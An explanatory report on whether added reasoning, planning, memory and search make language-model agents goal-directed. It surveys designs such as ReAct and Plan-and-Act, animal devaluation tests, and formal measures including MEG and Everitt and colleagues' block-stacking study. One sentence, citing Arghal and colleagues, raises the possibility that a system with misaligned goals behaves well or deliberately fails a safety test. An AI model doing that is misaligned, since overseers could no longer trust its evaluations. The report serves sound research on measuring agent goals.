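# Does reasoning or planning scaffolding make AI agents goal-directed?

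## Language-model agents, their added parts and the argument at issue

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a large language model (a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) chooses actions that ordinary software carries out. Such agents fix bugs in code, fill in web forms, look up facts and play text games. Developers usually have the model reason in writing before acting, or add planners, memory stores, search procedures and routines that review failed attempts, hoping the agent will complete more tasks. When it does, it is natural to describe the improved system as knowing what it is trying to achieve, because it made a plan, followed it and succeeded. Whether better performance supports that description is disputed, and the answer depends on how the added parts work.

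### From text to action

A language model on its own takes one text, the prompt, and returns another, the output. It keeps nothing between calls. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, a 2026 paper, concludes that a model alone is not an agent, because it does not run a continuing loop. A surrounding program supplies the loop. It assembles a prompt from the user's instruction and a list of available actions, sends the prompt to the model, and searches the output for an action such as a click or a command. It carries out the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the next prompt. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the program reaches a step limit.

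The prompts and code around the model form its scaffold, which determines what input the model receives, when the program calls the model and what happens to its output. Many recent papers use the word "harness" instead, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), current usage mostly reserves "agent" for systems in which the model chooses the actions and their order, as opposed to workflows, which may also call a model repeatedly but follow a sequence that a programmer fixed beforehand. Some planning additions make an agent more like a workflow, because the program takes over part of the ordering.

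Definitions of "agent" often include a goal. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent functionally as a goal-directed closed-loop system. They also write that the goal conditions a particular run and is not an internal component of the agent. "Goal" here therefore means the task someone gives the agent, and the definition doesn't settle this report's question. A less demanding definition, on which an agent is a model run in a loop with its outputs turned into actions, also leaves open whether the system pursues anything.

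An agent's policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that maps what it observes to what it does. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) write it in *ReAct* as π(aₜ | cₜ), the probability of action a at step t given the context c, which contains every observation and action so far. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the policy. It succeeds if it meets the task's condition, and the success rate is the share of trajectories that do. If the task is to find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000 on a classifieds site, for example, the benchmark's designers supply a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Success depends only on the outcome of a run, not on why the agent took the steps that led to it.

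### What developers add

The simplest addition is chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed worked examples before the test question, using eight for most of their arithmetic tests. Each example had a question, written steps and an answer (e.g., Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he has 5 + 6 = 11). The model continues the pattern and writes out steps for the new question before answering it. The model itself does not change, but it generates each word from all the text before it, so the steps become part of the input to the answer and can influence it, though they may not in every case.

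A reasoning model writes such chains without a special prompt because its developers trained it to, so the addition is part of the model itself. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one way to do this, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. For each question, the model produced 16 outputs, each with its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. Automatic checks rewarded correct answers and correct formatting equally. The training procedure then compared each output's reward r with the rewards in its group, computing (r − mean) / standard deviation, and shifted the model toward the outputs that scored above average. In this first stage, no reward depended on what the reasoning said. Later stages added examples of readable reasoning and rewards for helpfulness and safety.

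In a ReAct loop, the model alternates between written reasoning and action. Yao and colleagues set this up by expanding the set of possible actions to include any piece of language. A "thought" is then an action that leaves the environment unchanged and returns no observation, but adds to the context for the next step. The prompt contains the task and one to six example runs written by humans. The model produces a mixture of thoughts and actions, and the program executes only the actions. In a household text game, the model uses thoughts to break the task into subgoals, suggest where a pepper shaker might be and keep track of progress. The design is still in use. *SkVM* (2026) describes LLM agents in general as working in a ReAct loop, and names Claude Code among the widely used harnesses.

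Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning in agents, express the think-then-act pattern by splitting the policy in two. With z for the reasoning and c for the context, the split reads

π(zₜ, aₜ | cₜ) = π_reason(zₜ | cₜ) · π_exec(aₜ | cₜ, zₜ).

The formula is just the chain rule of probability, so it holds even for an agent that would take the same action whatever it had written. To know whether the reasoning guides the action, we need to know how much the second factor changes when z changes.

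Plan-then-execute designs assign planning and execution to separate components. In *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a planner model receives the user's request and returns a list of high-level steps. An executor model receives the plan and the current web page and returns a concrete action. If the user asks to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the planner lists two steps: open the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor carries out the first step with a click. A fixed plan works poorly when something unexpected happens, such as a search returning nothing, so the planner also writes a new plan after each executor step. After the click reveals the top contributor's name, the planner includes it in the new plan.

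How far ahead to plan is a trade-off. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) observes that an agent that replans after each step stays responsive to its surroundings but loses some coherence. In many systems, only the plan's presence in the prompt holds the agent to it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which the model declares one of four planning modes and a deterministic router passes the task to an executor built for that mode, so that the program as well as the model keeps the agent on course.

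Tree search compares several continuations before choosing one. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to partial solutions written by a language model. In one puzzle, the model must combine four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, to make 24. It proposes next equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, and rates each resulting position as sure, maybe or impossible, partly by trying ways to combine the remaining numbers. This is lookahead, which means choosing an option by simulating what would follow from it. A conventional search algorithm keeps the five best positions and repeats the procedure.

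In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) moved the search from text into the environment. Their program gets up to five candidate actions from the model, performs each on the website, and queues the resulting pages. It separately prompts the model with the user's instruction and screenshots to score how promising a page is from 0 to 1. The program explores from the most promising page, backtracks when another branch scores higher, and stops when a score passes a threshold or it uses up its search budget of 20. It then returns to the best page found.

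The model keeps no state between calls, and memory makes up for this. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. After each step a procedure updates the store, perhaps summarising or deleting entries, and before the next step another procedure retrieves what seems relevant and adds it to the prompt. These procedures may follow fixed rules, the model may issue its own commands to save and look up entries, or developers may train it to manage the store. In Du's notation the active goals are a separate input to the policy, alongside the current observation and whatever is retrieved from memory, so an agent can lose its goal. In Du's example, an early instruction never to call a production database directly can vanish after several rounds of summarising.

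Reflection uses memory to carry lessons from one attempt to the next. In *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the trajectory, and another model call turns the score and the trajectory into a short written lesson. The prompt for the next attempt includes the latest lessons, usually one to three. For the household game, the experimenters also wrote a crude rule that stopped the run and triggered a reflection if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions.

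### One task, three designs

A small navigation task shows how these designs differ. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model moves one cell at a time through a maze drawn in text symbols. A locked door blocks the way to the goal square. The agent picks up a key by stepping onto it, and the door opens when the agent stands next to it with the key. In the prompt's sample layout, the agent starts at row 2, column 1, the key is in the same row at column 5, the door is at row 3, column 3, and the goal is directly below the door. The shortest solution takes eight moves: four right to the key, two left, and two down through the door to the goal.

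Without a loop, a bare model could only write a list of moves for somebody else to make. In the simplest loop, it receives the rules and the grid, outputs the word RIGHT, and then receives the redrawn grid. After two moves, the agent is directly above the door and two cells above the goal. The correct next move is RIGHT again, which takes the agent away from the goal. The computation that produces this move happens inside the network and leaves no written trace.

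A ReAct agent in the same cell might first write that the door is locked and the key is further along the row, and then output RIGHT. The sentence stays in the context. When it reaches the key, the agent might write that it can now go back to the door.

In a planner-executor design, the planner reads the rules and the grid and returns three steps: reach the key, return to the cell above the door, and go through the door to the goal. The executor receives the first step and outputs RIGHT until the agent has the key. Then the program sends it the second step. In a strict version of this design, the executor's input includes the waypoint but not the reason for going there, which appears only in the planner's prompt and output.

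All three designs can produce the same eight moves and the same success score, even though they arrive at their actions in different ways. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something, for example by editing the plan or deleting the reasoning. In one variant, Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the now useless key in place.

### The argument

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects its actions because they serve a goal. Researchers have proposed several formal measures of it, which differ in how they treat that "because". The argument from better performance to goal-directedness has four premises:

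1. Added reasoning or planning raises success on tasks of many steps.
2. It does so because the system selects actions in the light of the goal and the plan it has written.
3. A system that selects actions in this way is goal-directed.
4. The system so described is the AI agent, not the surrounding program or the user.

If all four premises hold, the gain in performance is evidence that the agent pursues a goal. Each premise can be challenged separately. A critic of premise 1 says that the additions do not help, or help only with certain tasks and models. A critic of premise 2 accepts the gain but explains it differently. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), for example, attributes it to worked examples that closely resemble the test task. A critic of premise 3 grants that the plan steers the actions but holds that goal-directedness requires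 more, such as keeping to the goal when circumstances change. A critic of premise 4 says the goal belongs to the user who set it, or to the program that stores and enforces the plan.

That last denial is more reasonable than it may sound. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) models an agent's overall policy as a function of the language model's policy and the scaffold's policy. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that a gain from restructuring how an agent plans is a real advance for the whole system but does not by itself show that the underlying model has become more capable. In tree search, for example, the model scores options by how well they serve the instruction, and a few lines of ordinary code pick the highest-scoring one. Together these steps look like a textbook case of goal-directed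 choice, but the model performs only the first.

The argument's conclusion could also be true even if the argument fails. A bare model that finds the key without writing any text may still be pursuing the goal square. In that case, a planner might add only capability, meaning what the system can do on a task when asked to do nothing else.

The answer affects how people predict an agent's behaviour, judge its risks and correct its mistakes. An observer who knows that an agent is trying to reach the goal square can expect it to take a new route when the old one closes, whereas an agent that has only learned a familiar sequence of moves may walk into the wall. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so served those goals. This worry presupposes that the system has goals. In *ReAct*, Yao and colleagues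 suggest that a person can correct an agent mid-run by editing its thoughts, which works only if the thoughts guide what the agent does. If the scaffold is what keeps the agent working towards its goal, designers should make the correction in the program.

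## Defining goal-directedness by behaviour

A rat may press a lever that delivers food because it wants the food, or out of habit. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if it depends on the rat remembering and valuing the outcome, and a habit if the surroundings trigger it without the outcome coming to mind. The rat gets the food either way, so an experimenter can't tell from its success rate why it is pressing. The same is true of an AI agent that completes its tasks. Psychologists tested for the difference by changing something and watching what the animal did next.

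### The outcome-devaluation test

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Experimenters first train a rat to press a lever for food pellets. They then give it pellets without the lever and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick, so that it comes to dislike the pellets. Control rats get the same pellets and the same injection, but on separate days. Finally, the experimenters let both groups press the lever again but deliver no pellets, because a rat that received one could learn on the spot that pressing now leads to something nasty. If the rat presses less than the controls do, it must be combining its knowledge that pressing produces pellets with its separately learned dislike of them. If it keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat, it is acting out of habit.

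The classic finding, which *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits to Adams, is that devaluing a reward changes the behaviour of moderately trained animals but not heavily trained ones. Bouton's experiments suggest, however, that animals can be very practised at a task and still work for the outcome. Rats that earned pellets only while a 30-second tone sounded were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can be enough to create a habit in other set-ups. Habit formation depended on how predictable the reward was. Rats formed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half of the tones did.

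The test has been harder to interpret in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that failed to produce habits through repetition. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that the devaluation had not worked in studies that reported habits. Participants in those studies ate one of two foods until they were full, and some then kept pressing the key that earned it, possibly because they wanted the food for later. The team instead tested 107 students with money, changing a response that had earned money so that it lost money. Far fewer students persisted, and those who did were more often people for whom the devaluation had been less effective, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. Persistence is therefore evidence of habit only if the outcome has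 lost its value for that person.

The test also works on software. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* devalued a simulated agent's food by changing its reward from 1 to −1. A language-model agent has no such number to change while it runs, so an experimenter has to alter the task. Arghal and colleagues did something similar when they removed the locked door from a maze but left the key, which no longer had a use. An agent that still fetches the key might be repeating a familiar pattern, or it might not have noticed that the door is gone, much as some of the students hadn't understood that a response now cost them money.

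### Dennett's intentional stance

In the psychologists' account, a goal-directed rat has some representation of the food in memory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system, whatever is inside it, when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. This means treating the system as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern its choices, rather than explaining it from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance.

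*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. For a game-playing computer, the goal is the more useful description. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo picks moves directly from the position, and it plays at a high level even without the program's search procedure. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

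The intentional stance suits the Go network even though the network has no search procedure of its own. So by Dennett's standard, a system can have a goal without a planning component. Adding one matters only if it makes the system's behaviour easier to predict from its goal. Philosophers disagree about whether goals ascribed this way are real features of a system or just useful interpretations of it, but applying the standard doesn't require settling that.

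### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical score. The score is roughly how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a stated goal than by guessing at random. To calculate it, we need to know how a system with that goal would behave. Assuming perfect success would be too strict, because a clumsy system can have a goal too.

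MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can smell which side the cheese is on, and moves towards it or away from it. A utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Depending on its policy, the mouse's expected utility can be anywhere from −1 to 1. For each value, they take the policy that achieves it with the most randomness, or entropy, so that their prediction assumes only that level of success. For an expected utility of 0.6, this policy moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. These policies make up the maximum entropy policy set, written Π_U, which ranges from always getting the cheese, through moving at random, to always avoiding it.

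The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π with respect to U is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the system has when it decides, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm increases with the probability π′ gives to the action the system takes, and the second is the value uniform guessing would achieve. The sum adds the differences between them across decisions, E_π averages over the system's behaviour, and the maximum selects the π′ that predicts that behaviour best.

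Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The policy that best predicts the mouse also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing evenly between the two moves gives ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

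Predictability alone isn't enough for a high score. A mouse that always turns right is predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time. Every policy in Π_U treats the two sides alike, so none predicts the mouse's turns better than a coin toss, and its score for cheese is 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure. One is that it does not change if we multiply the utilities by any nonzero number or add a constant to them. This is desirable because the units are arbitrary, and a mouse that gets +10 and −10 has the same preferences as one that gets +1 and −1. Since the multiplier may be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, but they note that the measure could instead give negative scores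 to policies that do worse than random.

The measure also has bounds:

0 ≤ MEG_U(π) ≤ Σ_D log |dom(D)|.

A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores 0, and a policy that is the only optimal one, or the only worst one, reaches the upper bound. The bound is ln 2 (about 0.69) for one choice between two options and 8 ln 4 (about 11.1) for eight moves with four possible directions each, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths are not comparable. The score is also 0 whenever the system's decisions have no causal influence on the utility, so a mouse can't be goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather, however regular its habits.

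### What a higher score can mean

A mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.6 scores only about 0.02. Imagine that it has a poor sense of smell, and that somebody hangs a lamp over the cheese. If the mouse now picks the right side 80% of the time, its score rises almost tenfold, to 0.19, though it wants the cheese no more than it did before. In this example the score depends on nothing except the success rate p:

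MEG = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Above one half, anything that makes the mouse more accurate raises the score.

The same thing happens in a larger environment. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. They made the policies noisier by replacing the best move with another one a given fraction of the time. As that fraction rose from 0.1 to 0.5, goal-directedness towards the environment's reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20. The noisier policies were still aiming for the same square, but less reliably.

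If we define goal-directedness as MEG, better performance almost automatically counts as more goal-directedness. A planner that helps an agent find the key and the door will usually raise the agent's score, whether it made the agent base its choices on the goal or only supplied information the agent lacked. Arghal and colleagues therefore treat capability as a possible confounder of behavioural measures, and *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a model uses the capabilities it has.

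MEG also can't distinguish habit from goal-directed action as the devaluation test does. A rat that presses from habit and a rat that presses because it wants the pellets can have the same policy throughout training, and would then have the same score for pellets. Their behaviour differs only after the experimenters spoil the pellets. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only behaviour in the conditions observed. They suggest that testing behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from goals that merely happen to predict behaviour well, and leave this to future work.

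### Three other definitions

Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. They call a system a device if the better description is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if it is a function that the system optimises. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a set of possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over a set of possible devices. They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons as candidate goals. The candidate devices chose each move from the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was an agent came out at more than 99.8%. When it ran in circles, or turned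 each time it met a wall, the device description won easily. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the possible 36 still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

Orseau and colleagues compare the goal-based explanation of behaviour with a simple reflex, whereas MEG compares it with random guessing. A regular but purposeless system can therefore score well on MEG if some utility function happens to fit it. A reflex is the more relevant alternative for a language-model agent that has learned a familiar sequence of moves, though writing down a fair set of reflexes would be much harder for a large neural network than for a triangle.

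In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this approach looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so the method might classify it as an agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, but a profit-maximising firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

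"Discovering Agents" makes this precise with causal graphs in which each variable is paired with a second one, its mechanism, which sets how the variable depends on its causes. In the paper's mouse example, the floor is icy. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse should choose right. If the ice makes it slip the wrong way more than half the time, it should choose left, and a mouse that knows about the ice will. A variable counts as a decision if its mechanism responds to changes in a downstream mechanism, and stops responding once the experimenters cut the variable off from its effects. Similarly, if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that position mattered to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

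Whether a system counts as an agent under this definition depends on where we draw its boundary. An existing thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained reinforcement-learning policies similarly, because these change only with retraining. A language-model agent is a less clear case, because its weights are also fixed but it reads instructions. If we add to the prompt that doors now open without keys and the agent walks straight to the door, it has adapted without retraining. This definition is the closest of these to the devaluation test, and the hardest for an agent to satisfy merely by succeeding more often.

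MacDermott and colleagues point out that this approach requires someone to decide which variables are mechanisms, so the same mouse can count as an agent in a graph that labels them and not in an equivalent graph that doesn't. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is an agent, whereas MEG measures how goal-directed the system is.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't ask about a particular goal. They call a policy goal-directed if it is near-optimal for many sparse reward functions, meaning functions that give reward in only a few states or transitions. Sparseness serves as a stand-in for simplicity. Almost any behaviour is optimal for some contrived reward function, but few behaviours are optimal for one that pays out in only a handful of places, and earning such a reward usually takes foresight. One version of their measure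 is a ratio,

G(π) = P(π | sparse rewards) / P(π | random policies).

G is the probability of getting π by drawing a sparse reward function at random and solving for a good policy, divided by the probability of getting π by drawing a policy at random. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from a sparse reward, G is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

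In random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature for the classifier was whether the policy chose to stay in its current state. Policies rated as goal-directed stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B with a training signal from one random token per sequence, from ten, or from all of them. A classifier using the models' internal activations ranked the three correctly on a second dataset. Sparse training therefore leaves a detectable trace, but a one-token signal is only analogous to a distant reward. G also doesn't specify a goal, so a high value wouldn't show whether an agent was pursuing the task its user set.

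### Is there an objective measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. It begins with a technical objection to MEG. If there is no cheese in the grid, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering about looks the same as pursuing the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. However, by the theorem about causal influence, every such mouse gets a score of 0. They know the theorem, and answer that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true but not a problem for MEG, because a score of 0 means that the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than guessing.

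The measure still can't detect the pursuit of something unattainable from the failed pursuit alone. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid scores 0, although most people would say that it is looking for cheese. An agent that searches a classifieds site for a cheap red Toyota also scores 0 if none is for sale. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a low score shows a lack of evidence, not a lack of a goal, and an experimenter can always add cheese and test the mouse again.

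In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the theorem covers this case depends on how one formalises it. But the formula gives a score of 0, because all policies have the same expected utility and the most random of them is the uniform one. A utility function that depended on which side the mouse fell in from would give a different result, but it would describe a different goal.

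Their question about granularity is harder to answer. Is the mouse after this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to its hunger? We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and the same behaviour may fit both descriptions equally well. In the CliffWorld experiments, for example, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four, and the optimal policy scored 18.9 for the true reward. When they let a neural network search for a better-fitting utility function, the score rose to 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour was better evidence of a goal limited to those squares than of the broader goal for which it was optimal.

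Defenders can reply with more experiments, such as swapping the cheddar for cream cheese or blocking the nearest squares. Experiments can separate any two goals that would lead to different actions in some situation the experimenter can arrange, but there are always more candidate goals to rule out. The objection therefore stands against claims to have found exactly what a system wants. It is a weaker objection to testing whether an agent pursues the task it was given, because the instruction and the benchmark's success condition already supply the candidate goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that for agents that take instructions, the utility function has to include the instruction as a variable. Otherwise an agent that faithfully follows a different instruction on each run could look aimless.

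Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other does, and if they are competing, the best move for each depends on the other's policy. The causal graph then contains a cycle, and the computation required by known methods for solving such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The score becomes computable again if the second mouse's policy is held fixed and treated as part of the first one's environment. That is reasonable when the other agents don't react to the one being scored. When they do react, the score describes the agent only against those particular opponents, and predictions from it may fail once they adapt.

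Kenton and colleagues' method allows for several agents, but it has trouble separating agents that share a goal. In their example of a robot helping a human with the same utility, the procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. A planner and an executor working on one user's request are in much the same situation. The difficulty with several agents therefore also remains, including in systems created by adding planning components.

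Rajcic and Søgaard therefore conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the framework used to model it. Defenders of such measurements largely accept this. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative in the title, and their probability depends on the observer's prior assumptions. Kenton and colleagues write that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the variables in the model. They show that a common learning system, in which a critic guides an actor's choices, counts as two agents in a detailed graph and one in a coarser graph. With MEG, the mouse that always turns right scores 0 when the target is cheese and 0.69 when the target is its own direction of travel. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. *Formalising the intentional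 stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle.

The numbers depend on the choice of environment, variables and utility function, but once these are fixed, anyone who does the calculation for the 0.8 mouse gets 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. An experimenter can therefore compare an agent with and without a planner, as long as the goal, the environment and the boundary of the system are the same both times. Keeping the boundary the same is difficult because the planner is an addition to the system, and a measure applied to the whole system will count the planner's contribution as the agent's.

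## Telling goal-directedness apart from capability

A planner can raise an agent's success rate, and with it the agent's maximum entropy goal-directedness, either by giving the agent a new ability or by getting it to use one it had left unused, such as checking a result before acting on it. Only the second looks like a more determined pursuit of the goal.

Failures are ambiguous for the same reason. If an agent stacks the wrong blocks when asked for the tallest possible tower, it may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may measure well but have stopped after one reading. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know how well the agent measures blocks when that is its only task.

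### Scoring an agent against its own abilities

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as an agent's tendency to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their score compares what the agent achieves with what it could achieve:

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max over π* in Π_c of E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀]).

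R is the return, which measures how well a run went, and E[R_π] is the average return of the agent's policy π. The policy π₀ picks actions at random. Π_c contains all policies with the agent's level c of the relevant capabilities, so the maximum is the best average return those capabilities allow. The score is the agent's average return minus the random policy's, divided by that maximum minus the random policy's.

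An agent that does as well as its capabilities allow scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A negative score means the agent does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the experimenter underestimated its capabilities. Because the score is relative to the agent's own abilities, a clumsy agent that builds a mediocre tower can still score 1 if that is the best tower it can build.

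Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this approach could in theory control for capability, and suggest that it might handle their mouse and black hole, or a stone that craves cheese but can't move. But in both cases the best possible return equals the random return, so the formula comes to 0/0 and gives no score. The measure works only on tasks where ability affects the return, and if the effect is small, a little noise in the returns will change the score a lot.

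In an interim research report, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) instead counted competence as part of goal-directedness, because an agent that can't carry out a harmful goal poses less danger. In their simulated business, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o chose investments under a budget, the models did worst when the prompt told them to act without writing out any reasoning. By that definition, written reasoning made the models more goal-directed. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, the result is inconclusive, because reasoning may have improved the models' arithmetic and planning without changing how fully they used those skills.

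### The block-stacking experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested their measure on a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure any block's height, but the readings vary around the true height with a standard deviation of 10%. One reading of a 9 cm block therefore has a typical error of 0.9 cm, and the average of nine readings has a typical error of 0.3 cm. The researchers tell the model in the prompt that the readings are noisy, that repeating them helps and that it can take as many as it needs.

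There are four main tasks. In Information Gathering, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. In Cognitive Effort, the prompt gives the heights, and the model has to divide all the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible. This requires comparing many arrangements but no measuring. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers it has chosen, one command at a time. Each command has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status update has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant excerpt from Wikipedia. In the Combined task, the prompt also omits the heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

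The experimenters estimated what each model could do by testing it separately on the parts of these tasks. They asked it to estimate the height of one block, list possible arrangements, work out the height of a tower, pick the best arrangement and build towers they had specified. They recorded the size of its errors each time.

A simulation then combined the parts. For Information Gathering, it took the true block heights from an actual run and added to each an error drawn from the model's height estimates. It then chose the two blocks that looked tallest and recorded their true combined height. For example, if the blocks measure 9.5, 8.8 and 8.4 cm and the errors are −0.2, −0.4 and +0.3, the estimates are 9.3, 8.4 and 8.7. The simulated agent stacks the first and third blocks and gets 17.9 cm, but the best tower is 18.3 cm. The average over 10,000 such draws is the expected return for a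 model that measures every block as carefully as it measures one. The baseline comes from pairs of blocks chosen at random. For the Combined task, the simulation also drew the number of arrangements the model could think of and its errors in evaluating, choosing and building them.

In March and April 2025, the team ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using 30 random seeds for each combination of task and number of blocks. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newest were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All eight are now well behind the best systems, so their scores don't describe current models.

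### What the models left unused

Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested fell short of full goal-directedness. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest. Both still seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gaps were too small for the researchers to be certain.

Measuring was the main weakness. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

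Taking fewer readings is sometimes sensible. To build the tallest tower, an agent only has to know which two blocks are tallest, so it can safely stop measuring one that is clearly short. Gemini 1.5 Pro did this on an Information Gathering run with four blocks. It measured each block once, measured each of the two that looked tallest three more times, and built the best possible tower. But most models chose worse blocks than their measuring ability allowed, which would not have happened if they had generally saved effort this sensibly.

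The goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness scores on it because they built towers as well within the full task as they did separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost flawlessly when that was their only task. They received lower scores because they did no better than the others on the full task.

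Long prompts could also explain the shortfall, since language models often get worse as their input grows. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time, in a single conversation at least as long as the original task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same steps themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception, because it did worse on the Combined task in long conversations. Length therefore explains some of the shortfall but not most of it.

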